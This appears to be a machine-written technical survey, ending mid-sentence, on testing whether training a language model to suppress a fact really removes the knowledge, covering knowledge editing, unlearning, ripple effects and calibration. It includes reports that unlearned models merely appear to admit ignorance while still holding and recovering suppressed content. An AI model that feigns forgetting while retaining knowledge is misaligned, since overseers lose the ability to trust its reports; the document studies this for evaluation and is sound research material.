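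Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. On average, prompting beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. With GPT-3, it scored between 78% and 90%.

Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 failures for each combination of method and model.

| Model | Method | Old answer | Abstains | Wrong or unrelated answer |
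|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-2 | Fact in prompt | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX | Fact in prompt | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA | ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA | Fact in prompt | 11% | 71% | 18% |

In every case, at least 68% of the failures were abstentions or new errors. An edit that fails to propagate therefore often makes the model unable to answer questions about the implied facts, or makes it answer them wrongly, rather than leaving its earlier answers unchanged.

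A developer testing a penalty should record the same three kinds of failure, because each points to a different problem. If the goal is silence and the question is about the river, "the Seine" is correct, "I don't know" suggests that the model is refusing too broadly, and "the Danube" suggests that its knowledge has been damaged. If the goal is removal, "I don't know" is correct, and "the Seine" shows that the model still has knowledge from which it could infer Paris.

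RippleEdits doesn't cover distant facts. For example, Cohen and colleagues say that changing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, but their questions don't check this. A developer still needs separate tests for associated facts.

### Longer chains and newer editors

Some implied facts take more than one step to reach. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests these with questions that depend on chains of two to four facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. After editing with ROME, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the multi-step questions correctly. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of the original versions correctly. Prompting it to reason step by step raised the score after editing to 19.9%.

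The position of the changed fact in the chain may also matter. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates questions in which the edited fact comes first from those in which it comes second, and tests each step alone. A developer can do the same with "Which river runs through the French capital?", where the target fact comes first, and the question about Victor Hugo's native country, where it comes second. If the model can no longer say where Hugo was born, it may fail the Hugo question even if it can still name the French capital.

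Newer editing methods have not solved the problem. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on GPT-J with RippleEdits. On average, the methods correctly updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed but disturbed 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit, which restricts its updates to protect existing knowledge, disturbed the most, at 71.2%.

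Huang and colleagues then tested their own method, which plans the changes for an edit and its related facts together. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 72.1% on logical generalization and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 60.5% and 55.7% for AlphaEdit. They made 839 edits to the same model in batches of ten, so damage could build up. They also gave every method the related facts as additional edits, whereas training with only a penalty doesn't supply those facts.

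The type of training makes a large difference. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, taught Qwen3-32B realistic changes, such as a company appointing a new chief executive. The table gives the model's accuracy when it answered without first reasoning in writing.

| Method | Edited fact | Questions that depend on it |
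|---|---:|---:|
| ROME | 90.3% | 3.0% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 3.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5% | 4.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions | 100% | 86.5% |

Gao and colleagues' own method raised accuracy on the dependent questions to 93.8%. It puts each new fact in a background story and has the original model write questions that use the fact as an intermediate step. The model then learns to answer these questions as a copy given the story would.

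Ordinary fine-tuning is more like an output penalty than ROME is, because fine-tuning and output penalties both update the weights by gradient descent. This result therefore suggests that gradient training can change a model's answers about implied facts. But the fine-tuning examples supplied a new answer, and most of the new facts were about fictional people the model had no beliefs about. On MQuAKE's less plausible edits, the fine-tuned model did much worse on questions that depended on the edit and answered only 52.7% of questions about neighbouring facts correctly.

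Model size may matter too. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that smaller models have a larger gap between recalling an edited fact and reasoning with it.

Even rewording a question about the edited fact can reveal that the change is shallow. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used nine editing methods to change facts such as an actress's mother tongue from French to English. On one dataset, the edited Llama 3 models gave the new answer to 96 to 98% of ordinary prompts, but also to 67 to 77% of prompts that ended in "is not", where it was wrong. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B completed 93.4% of the edited statements with the new answer, but accepted only 37.3% of them when asked to judge them true or false.

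A penalty could instead make the model avoid the word "Paris" whatever the sentence means. A developer can check this with a true-or-false question and with a prompt such as "The capital of France is not Lyon but". If the model avoids "Paris" when asked directly for the capital but accepts "Paris is the capital of France" as true, the penalty has probably changed only one way of expressing the fact.

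### Finding a way back to the target

RippleEdits and MQuAKE test whether a change to the target reaches its consequences. After suppression, a developer also needs to know whether other facts still lead back to the target. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* describes a way to measure this, which works in four steps:

1. Starting from the target's subject, the researchers ask the model about candidate facts from a large database, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the possible answers.
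2. They keep a fact if the model chooses "Yes" and its answer has an entropy of at most 1.
3. They repeat the search from each person, place or object they reach, following paths of up to three facts.
4. Another language model reads only the facts they kept, along with the confidence in each, and rates from 0 to 5 how strongly they support the target.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is between the three answers:

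H = −Σ p log₂ p

With probabilities of 0.90 for "Yes" and 0.05 for each alternative, H is 0.57, so the fact stays in. With probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, it is 1.37, so the fact is left out. The forgetting score is then the average over all targets of

(rating before − rating after) / rating before

A rating that falls from 5 to 4 therefore contributes 0.2, even if the model no longer states the target when asked.

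One target fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the entropy of the model's answer from 0.25 to 1.13, so the fact no longer counted as known. The model remained fairly confident that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owned the building. From these two facts, the judge inferred that the firm had created the building. That inference is plausible but far from certain, since an architect known for working with a property company may not have designed everything the company owns.

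The ratings are a reasonable but inexact guide to such clues. On 50 targets, they correlated strongly with the average ratings of three doctoral students. The students sometimes missed connections in large sets of facts, and the judge sometimes missed connections that took several steps.

Keeping only facts the model was more confident about made unlearning look more successful, because it left out weaker clues that could still support an inference. A developer who wants to remove the fact that Paris is the capital of France should therefore check related facts the model is less confident about, such as where ambassadors to France live.

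The method can also make severe damage look like successful forgetting. When the researchers applied gradient ascent to all the weights of a Llama 3 model, training on plain sentences gave a forgetting score of only 0.076 and left 95.1% of neighbouring answers unchanged. Training on questions with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as options raised the score to 0.622 but left only 26.2% of neighbouring answers unchanged. The test used the same answer format, so a model that had just become less likely to answer "Yes" would appear to have forgotten many facts. Using several question formats would help separate this bias from lost knowledge.

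Supporting facts can disappear even when the target barely weakens. With LoRA and gradient ascent on plain sentences, the search found only 23.1% of the original supporting facts after training, but the forgetting score was 0.059. The remaining facts were apparently enough for the judge to infer most targets. The search stops wherever a link is missing, so it may have missed supporting facts that the model still knew. Asking the model directly about the target would not reveal any real loss of these facts.

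### Asking a model to reinvent what it must not mention

The experiment closest to training with an output penalty used algorithms rather than ordinary facts. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models not to disclose a well-known algorithm, then gave them programming problems that required it. They did this separately for 20 algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network.

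Each model was first trained on examples of refusals, then with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a readable answer that revealed nothing about the algorithm and 0 otherwise. A KL penalty and additional training on code and mathematics helped preserve the model's other abilities. The forget set contained only questions about the algorithm as a concept, not the programming problems used in the later test.

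After training, 90 to 96% of the models' answers to test questions revealed nothing about the target. The researchers then asked each model to invent a method fast enough to solve a given problem. The model could run code and received feedback from a copy of itself after each failed attempt. The table shows the average success rate over 128 attempts for each algorithm and level of help.

| Help given | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
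|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30.1% | 6.6% | 35.2% |
| High-level hint | 38.8% | 13.3% | 40.5% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 72.5% | 46.6% | 73.2% |

Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model. Before the penalty, the Qwen thinking model and Gemma could solve almost all the problems. The models usually recovered simple algorithms more easily than complex ones. Gemma, for example, recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 88.3% of its attempts without hints.

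When an attempt succeeds, the model may have worked the algorithm out from other knowledge, or it may have used a memory that the penalty had only hidden. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on the models' ability to invent such algorithms. For a developer who wants to remove a fact, the risk is that a model can pass a test made up of direct questions and still produce the suppressed content when a task needs it.

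Failures are also hard to interpret. The researchers took four models that had received no penalty and blocked them from writing the algorithms' names. This alone lowered the average recovery rate by 23.2 percentage points, although the models' weights had not changed, so they could not have lost any knowledge. A penalized model might likewise fail because it avoids a word that would normally help it recall the method.

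The step-by-step explanations greatly improved recovery, so the models must have kept many of the necessary programming skills. But some algorithms remained difficult. Even with a full explanation, the Qwen thinking model recovered Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every connection in a network exactly once, in only 4.7% of attempts. This could reflect damaged skills, a habit of avoiding the subject or the difficulty of the task itself. To tell these apart, a developer needs the original model's score with the same help.

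Training also damaged performance on tasks far removed from the targeted facts. Gemma's average score on the mathematics competition AIME25 fell from 82.2 to 68.0. After the penalty on the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, an algorithm used in file decompression, it fell to 45.6. The Qwen thinking model's score fell only from 81.3 to 78.9 after a penalty on the same algorithm, so the damage depended heavily on the model. A KL penalty and a retain set did not prevent the damage.

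A model can sometimes recover an algorithm by deriving it from general principles, but it can recover the capital of France only from particular facts, such as where the French parliament sits. The equivalent test would be a task that requires the answer without asking for it, such as planning a train trip to the French capital.

### Whether neighbouring facts hold together

A model may answer one question correctly because it has a coherent picture of the subject or because it has memorised an isolated answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, call the first a structured belief and the second isolated memorization. They wrote about eight neighbouring questions for each of 2,000 facts, covering things a model would need to know first, things that follow from the fact and other related topics. Their neighbour-consistency score is

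S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is the share of repeated attempts in which the model answers the target question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the corresponding shares for its m neighbours. Suppose a model always answers the target correctly but gets four neighbours right in 100, 90, 80 and 10% of attempts. Its score is then 0.52. The ordinary average for the neighbours would be 0.70, so the formula gives extra weight to a serious gap.

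Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%.

The study then compared facts with high and low scores under a range of such pressures. In one comparison, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8% for the 35% with the lowest. Three other models showed the same pattern, and the gap persisted in larger versions of Qwen2.5. Facts with many consistent neighbours may also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that consistency itself makes a belief more stable.

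A developer could compute this score before and after applying a penalty, but the score for the Paris fact should include only its neighbours, grouped by whether they should change. The penalty should lower the Paris fact's own probability, which would lower the full score even if every neighbouring fact survived. The full formula still works for a fact that should survive, such as Madrid being the capital of Spain. A lower score for the Madrid fact after training would indicate damage around it, even if the model still answered the direct question correctly every time.

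Xu and colleagues' result also suggests that a model's false denial may be easy to reverse. If a model denies that Paris is the capital but retains the beliefs that the parliament, the president and the embassies are there and that these belong in the capital, most of its related beliefs contradict the denial. A few questions about those facts might be enough to restore the original answer. Their experiments did not test suppressed facts, so this remains a prediction.

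### Contradictions or wider error

Training on a false claim sometimes changes related beliefs too. One small experiment used synthetic document finetuning to teach three false claims to two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The claims were that a new dwarf planet had been discovered, that cakes need unusual baking methods and that mathematical results depend on location. The experimenter used a truthfulness probe to estimate the probability each model gave to statements that would be more likely if the claims were true, and to unrelated control statements.

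| False claim | Change in related beliefs, 3 billion parameters | Change in related beliefs, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baking methods | +0.27 | −0.02 |
| Dwarf planet | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Mathematics | +0.10 | +0.16 |

All the related beliefs should have become more likely. They did in the smaller model, but its unrelated beliefs also changed. In the larger model, unrelated beliefs changed less, but the related ones updated consistently only for the claim about mathematics. Two models and 20 related statements per claim are too few to establish a general effect of model size. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's edits propagated better in larger models, so the training method may matter as well.

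When the new claim is false, there are drawbacks whether or not it spreads to related facts. Suppose a penalty leads a model to deny that Paris is the capital of France. If the denial does not spread, the model contradicts itself. It may tell one user that Paris is not the capital and another that the French government sits in the capital, on the banks of the Seine. Users can still get correct answers about the government and the river, but they can also use those answers to work out the fact the developer wanted to suppress.

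If the denial does spread, the model becomes more consistent but less accurate. It may start to say that the parliament is somewhere else, send travellers to the wrong city for an embassy, or get the history of the French government wrong. If ten true facts depend on the target and the denial spreads to all of them, the model could give eleven false answers instead of one. RippleEdits would count all ten changes as successes, because it measures agreement with the edit rather than with the real world.

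A model that says "I can't discuss that" makes no false claim that its answers about the parliament or the Seine would have to match. A developer who only wants the model to withhold the fact should therefore not aim for a high propagation score. If the model says "Lyon" instead, the developer should check its answers about the implied facts twice, once against what would be true if Lyon were the capital, to measure propagation, and once against the real world, to count the errors that have spread.

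## Testing whether confidence still tracks accuracy

A penalty can change a model's confidence in its answers to other questions even when those answers stay correct. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives a set of answers a probability of 0.8 each, about 80% of them are correct.

Software built on language models often relies on the model's confidence tracking its accuracy. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) describes a help system that sends the model's answer only if the answer's probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a human operator. An overconfident model would send out more wrong answers, while an underconfident one would pass operators questions it had answered correctly.

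### Measuring the gap

The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the N answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The signed miscalibration score, or MCS, keeps the direction of each gap:

MCS = Σ (n_b / N) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)

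A positive MCS means that the model is overconfident on the whole, and a negative one that it is underconfident.

Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.90 and gets 75% of them right. It gives the other half a confidence of 0.70 and gets 90% of those right. Then

ECE = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.175

MCS = 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.20 = −0.025

The signed score is the average confidence (0.80) minus the overall accuracy (0.825), so large overconfidence on some questions and large underconfidence on others almost cancel. A developer needs the ECE to see how large the miscalibration is and the MCS to see whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average.

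Neither score shows whether the model is more confident when it is right. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, point out that a model that guesses at random between four options, giving each a probability of 25%, can have an ECE of zero.

A risk-coverage curve fills this gap by ranking the answers from most to least confident and plotting the error rate (risk) when the model gives only the top 10%, 20% and so on (coverage). The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In the example above, the model is wrong 17.5% of the time if it answers everything and 25% if it gives only the more confident half, so withholding its less confident answers makes it less reliable. If the errors are spread evenly within each half, the AURC is 0.227. Swapping the two confidence levels would lower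 it to 0.123 without changing any answers.

All of these scores need a baseline from the original model, which may already be badly calibrated. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested ordinary models on 7,731 facts and found most of the models overconfident. The calibration error depended heavily on how they measured confidence. For Gemma 3 12B, a variant of ECE with the same number of answers in each bin was 0.193 when they took confidence from one wording of each fact, but 0.053 when they averaged confidence over five wordings.

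### Separating the target from everything else

A developer should calculate these scores separately for the target fact, its neighbours and unrelated questions. In a test of 1,000 questions, changing the model's answer to one of them can move the overall ECE by at most 0.002. The squeezing effect could therefore leave a model 91% confident that Lyon is the capital of France while barely changing the overall score.

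A single fact is also too little data to calculate a calibration error, because the model is either right or wrong about it. The developer can ask about the target fact in many wordings, or apply the same penalty to many facts in separate copies of the model and pool the results. If the goal is to remove the fact, high confidence in any city counts as a fault.

A refusal has no obvious confidence, so the test needs a rule for scoring it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests models on questions with four options, counts a refusal as 25% confidence in each option. This is reasonable for a model that doesn't know the answer, but it would make a model that is only withholding the answer look uncertain. An alternative is to prevent the refusal and record the answer the model gives instead.

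### Underconfidence about edited facts

Hasegawa and colleagues measured calibration on the edited facts themselves. They tested three editing methods, ROME, MEND and IKE, on ten models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. MEND uses small auxiliary networks to adjust the gradients of an edit, and IKE puts the new fact in the prompt without changing any weights. An answer counted as correct if it matched the edit, so "Syria" was correct after an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen. The researchers asked about each fact in the wording used for the edit and in a paraphrase.

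The table shows what happened when they edited Llama 3.2 3B with ROME.

| Measure | Edit wording, before | Edit wording, after | Paraphrase, before | Paraphrase, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 16.5% | 97.5% | 12.5% | 67.3% |
| ECE | 0.089 | 0.054 | 0.038 | 0.157 |
| MCS | −0.083 | −0.052 | −0.031 | −0.157 |

Calibration improved on the wording used for the edit but became much worse on the paraphrases. After the edit, the model gave the new answer to two-thirds of the paraphrases, but its confidence was too low for that success rate. The ECE and the MCS are equally large on the paraphrases, so the model was underconfident in every bin.

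On this dataset, ROME lowered the signed score for paraphrases in all ten models, from an average of about +0.02 to −0.08. IKE lowered it in nine. MEND had no consistent effect, but it often failed to make the edit. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that the methods produce underconfidence because an edit succeeds as soon as the new answer is more likely than any other, and nothing then raises its probability to match how often the model gives it.

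Part of the shift may be an artifact of the test. Before editing, no model got more than a third of the answers right on this dataset, and the two Qwen models got none. A model with zero accuracy can't be underconfident, so its signed score was almost bound to fall once accuracy rose. "Underconfident" is also relative to an answer key in which DiCaprio is Syrian, and any confidence in that answer is too much by real-world standards.

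These results apply most directly to training with a replacement answer such as "Lyon". A bare penalty could lead to a different pattern.

### Unstable answers after a single edit

A developer can also ask the same question repeatedly and see how much the answers vary. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, did this before and after single edits. They measured how much the answers varied when they repeated the same prompt, and how much the meaning drifted between paraphrases. They averaged the two to get an uncertainty U, then calculated its relative growth:

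ΔU = (U_after − U_before) / U_before

The table gives this growth for Llama 3 8B on three sets of edits.

| Method | Question answering | Recent facts | Counterfactuals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ROME | 44% | 58% | 47% |
| AlphaEdit | 31% | 49% | 24% |
| Fine-tuning | 57% | 84% | 26% |
| IKE | 40% | 79% | 16% |

Uncertainty grew in every case, including after fine-tuning, the method in the table that most resembles an output penalty. It also grew with IKE, which does not change the weights, so some of the increase may come from conflict between the new and old information rather than from damage to the network.

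Standard tests of editing can miss this problem because they often check only the first token of an answer. In one example, Gu, Zhang and colleagues edited a model to say that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. The edit received perfect scores for success and for preserving other facts. But when asked whether Thompson's teammate Stephen Curry had ever changed teams, the model now said Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors, a team he never played for.

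The researchers also had people score answers to 20 edited questions and related ones from 0 to 5. Average scores fell after edits with all three methods tested, by 0.43 points for AlphaEdit, 0.68 for MEMIT and 0.60 for ROME. Uncertainty grew by 35%, 43% and 54% respectively. The increase in uncertainty (ΔU) and the drop in scores ranked MEMIT and ROME differently, so ΔU is only a rough guide to how much worse the answers became.

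If an edit makes a model less accurate, lower confidence is appropriate, so greater uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration. A developer who finds that a penalised model's answers about Madrid vary more than before should check whether more of them are wrong before deciding whether its confidence is off.

### Preference training pushes the other way

Many models in public use are further trained on human preferences, with either DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hasegawa and colleagues found that these models were usually more overconfident than the versions without this training. Xiao and colleagues report ECEs between 14% and 20% for several preference-trained models, although the same models are typically well calibrated after pretraining.

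They attribute this to "preference collapse", in which training makes the model favour the preferred answer more strongly than people do. The effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces the collapse to the KL-regularised objective itself. In the standard theory, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one to the other. If 60% of people prefer answer A, those odds are 1.5 to 1. Suppose the original model considers both answers equally likely. After full training, its odds for A are

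1.5^(1/β)

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the top of the usual range, the odds are about 58 to 1, so a 60% majority becomes a probability of 0.98.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes a similar argument about DPO, which rewards the model for ranking the two answers correctly but not for assigning them realistic probabilities. If a developer uses DPO to train a model to prefer a refusal over "Paris", the training could make the model assign very high probability to the refusal. If the collapse carries over, the model could also become overconfident in its answers about other countries. None of these studies tested a penalty on a single fact, so the second effect is only a plausible risk.

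Reinforcement learning can also harm calibration when the reward depends on being correct. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-8B became more confident during GRPO training on mathematics, and its overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that a reward based on the model's confidence can make it overconfident or underconfident, depending on how the reward scores right and wrong answers. A reward that only checks whether an answer mentions Paris contains no information about accuracy, so it does nothing to keep the model calibrated.

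Hasegawa and colleagues note that editing a preference-trained model can bring its signed score closer to zero, because editing and preference training shift the score in opposite directions. This doesn't necessarily make the model's confidence reliable. After editing with IKE, the preference-trained version of Llama 2 7B had an MCS of only 0.010 on paraphrases, but its ECE was 0.068. As in the worked example, some answers were overconfident and others underconfident.

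### Confidence after unlearning and refusal training

Very few studies appear to have directly measured calibration before and after training a model to suppress a fact, whether through gradient ascent, refusals or a reinforcement learning penalty. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* does report expected calibration error (ECE), but apparently only to make its own test of the model's knowledge more reliable. The study rescaled Qwen3.5-27B's probabilities, which lowered its ECE from 0.144 to 0.062, and then used them to judge which facts the model knew.

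The closest evidence comes from *Unlearners Can Lie*, in which Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to forget hazardous biology. They gave the models multiple-choice questions about the forgotten material, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO often chose "I don't know", which looked like honest uncertainty.

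The researchers then replaced "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, and the models chose it just as often. When the researchers also shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the weather sentence 17.7%, both close to the 20% expected from random guessing. The models had learned to avoid the first four answer positions and had no particular preference for admitting ignorance.

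The entropy of the first token fell sharply after gradient ascent and NPO, as the models concentrated their probability on a few tokens, some of them rare or irrelevant. The models were therefore very confident about material they were supposed to have forgotten. Gu, Du and colleagues measured this only on the forget set, so it is unclear whether answers about neighbouring subjects also became more confident.

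A different use of gradient ascent seems to contradict this result. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) tried to make a model less certain by penalising its answers to 11,679 easy science questions, taking small steps and stopping early. They then trained a probe to estimate from the model's activations whether its answers were right, and applied the probe to the original model on harder questions.

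The probe was usually better calibrated than one trained without the penalty. For Llama 3.1 8B on the GPQA science questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) after the model had answered fell from 0.551 to 0.306. The uncertainty that gradient ascent produced was therefore similar enough to real uncertainty to be useful. But the probe became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones in only 4 of 12 comparisons.

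The amount of training may explain the difference between the two studies. In the earlier example, repeated penalties moved probability from Paris to Lyon. The entropy of the four answers rose from 1.2 bits to 1.5 after three steps, then fell to 0.5 after five, so the model first became less certain and then became confident in a new answer. Real networks are more complicated, but a developer could record the entropy during training and stop before it falls sharply.

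Gu, Du and colleagues applied refusal training to a model that had already forgotten the biology material, teaching it to say "I don't know". The model refused 63.4% of questions about the forgotten material, but it kept to its refusal in only about two-fifths of those cases when asked again. On common-sense questions, it confirmed 83.0% of its own answers as correct when it rechecked them, compared with 87.9% for the original model. It also became better at resisting misleading examples, so the effect on questions outside the forgotten material was mixed.

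*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines models trained with reinforcement learning to decide when to refuse. The researchers blocked the first token of a model's refusal and let it answer again, up to five times, to see what it would otherwise have said. When the training grader had the right answers, the accuracy of these forced answers was usually within half a percentage point of the untrained model's. But in 5 of 118 training runs, the model said "I don't know" to at least 95% of new questions and had also lost some of its answers.

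A developer can use the same technique to measure the calibration of a penalised model's forced answers about Madrid. Measuring how well the model refuses is a poor substitute. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), the refusal training that gave the best calibration did not give the best refusals.

### Facts that nobody edited

The broadest test of confidence outside the target is *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, September 2026). Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each building on the last, and then tested how the model chose between its memory and a document on facts about subjects that appeared in none of the edits.

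Suppose the model remembers that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and a document in the prompt names Barcelona. The score is

A = log P(Barcelona) − log P(Madrid)

where both probabilities are calculated with the document in the prompt. A positive score means that the model favours the document, a negative one means that it favours its memory, and the distance from zero shows how decisively it chooses. With probabilities of 0.8 for Barcelona and 0.1 for Madrid, A is 2.1.

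Anand tested the model on 174 facts that the original model had known confidently in three different wordings. Each document either agreed with the model's memory, reported a genuine change, made a plain false claim, or backed a false claim with unsupported authority. The model should follow a document that reports a genuine change and ignore one that makes a false claim. Anand ranked the model's choices by how decisive they were and calculated the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

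The next table compares several editing methods with the unedited model and with random noise that changed the same layers by the same amount as an edit. "Gentle" LoRA used conservative settings. The ECE comes from ordinary multiple-choice questions.

| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy | ECE | Perplexity | Rise in AURC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.6275 | 0.296 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise | 0.6250 | 0.313 | 9.90 | 0.005 |
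| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 0.299 | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 0.311 | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 0.6100 | 0.266 | 39.23 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 0.273 | 30.70 | 0.164 |

After gentle LoRA, accuracy on MMLU was identical and the ECE had barely changed, but the AURC rose about twenty times as much as it did with noise. The rise of 0.107 roughly equals the difference between the two rankings in the worked example, where the more confident half of the answers was either the more accurate half or the less accurate one.

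The damage was greatest where a user would most expect the model to be reliable. In the quarter of decisions where the edited model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. AlphaEdit's result also shows that ECE can be misleading, because its ECE improved slightly even though its accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. When Anand made the same edits in two other orders, the ECE rose to about 0.4.

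The average of A alone would not have shown most of the change. Gentle LoRA made the model more likely to favor its memory over documents and MEMIT had the opposite effect, but both raised the AURC by about 0.1. With both methods, the scores for false claims also varied less across facts, and after gentle LoRA their standard deviation was 36% lower. The model was treating more cases alike, whether or not the document should have been trusted.

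#### Ruling out simpler explanations

Anand used several controls to check that editing itself had caused the effect. Repeating the evaluation without any edits reproduced the baseline exactly. Shrinking all the scores proportionally would not have changed the AURC, because their ranking would have stayed the same. Anand also added random noise at five strengths, the strongest of which reduced MMLU accuracy to 0.3725. Even that noise raised the AURC by only 0.088, less than gentle LoRA or MEMIT did, although both left accuracy far higher.

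In another control, Anand trained each edit towards an answer that belonged to a different fact. After 100 edits with aggressive LoRA, this scrambled training reduced the spread of the scores about as much as the real edits had. Anand therefore treats the aggressive LoRA result as a side effect of fine-tuning and bases the main conclusion on the other methods. The side effect is still a drawback for someone applying a penalty by fine-tuning.

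Gentle LoRA raised perplexity from 9.80 to 28.96, a large increase of 1.08 in the average loss per token, which makes it harder to claim that the model's abilities were left intact. The strongest noise produced a similar perplexity, 25.97, and did about four-fifths as much damage to the AURC. From the gentle LoRA results alone, a sceptic could argue that most of the effect on the AURC reflects general damage that MMLU did not detect.

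MEMIT provides better evidence against that explanation. It raised perplexity only to 11.49 and lowered MMLU accuracy by about two points, but it worsened the AURC almost as much as gentle LoRA did. MMLU accuracy is also a less precise control than its four decimal places suggest, because all the published scores are multiples of 1/400, which implies a sample of 400 questions. Two models could score the same on that sample and still differ by a few points on the full test.

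#### Other models and real documents

The size of the effect depended on the model and the order of the edits. On Qwen, MEMIT raised AURC by similar amounts in two orders, 0.102 and 0.107. The main figure for gentle LoRA on Qwen appears to come from a single order. On Mistral-7B, gentle LoRA raised AURC by 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047 in three orders of the same 1,000 edits. Each increase was more than ten times the largest increase from noise, so the effect clearly occurs in both models, but its size on Mistral is uncertain.

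Anand then tested whether the result matters when a model answers freely from documents found by a search system. For every question, the system retrieved one correct document, one outdated one and one designed to mislead. Accuracy was 0.592 for the original model, 0.471 after gentle LoRA and 0.454 after MEMIT. All the models received the same documents, so the search can't explain the difference. Real searches would usually return fewer conflicting documents, so the losses would probably be smaller.

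The AURC correctly ranked five versions of the model by accuracy in this test, but predicting which facts would fail was harder. The decisiveness scores predicted failures fairly well after gentle LoRA, but after MEMIT they predicted them less well than the model's confidence before editing. A developer can therefore use the AURC to compare versions of a model but can't rely on it to identify which answers have become unsafe.

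#### From a thousand edits to one penalty

Anand's results concern the facts furthest from the target, but after far more training than a developer would need to suppress one fact. Dividing the damage by a thousand would not give a sensible estimate for a single edit, because how quickly damage builds up depends on the method. With gentle LoRA, perplexity had reached 22.07 after the first 100 edits, which accounts for about three-quarters of the total increase in loss. With MEMIT, it had risen only from 9.80 to 9.83 by then. Fine-tuning seems to do much of its harm early. A penalty on one fact also takes many training steps, so the number of facts alone is a poor guide to how far the weights move.

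The edits in this study also supplied new answers, and nobody has run the same test on a model trained only with penalties. A developer could run it on the original model and the penalised one. The questions should cover other capitals as well as unrelated subjects, each with documents that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Testing a third copy of the model, with random noise added to its weights that matches the size of the weight change from penalty training, would show how much of any change is specific to the penalty.

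## Testing whether the model stopped believing or only stopped saying

A model that no longer answers "Paris" may still treat Paris as the capital of France. To find out, researchers look at how the model divides probability between fixed answer options, whether its activations represent the fact as true, and whether it relies on the fact when reasoning about something else. Each of these tests can mislead, and an output penalty makes some of them less reliable.

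### Choosing between fixed answers

The cheapest test compares the probabilities of a true answer and a false one. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, define a model's belief as
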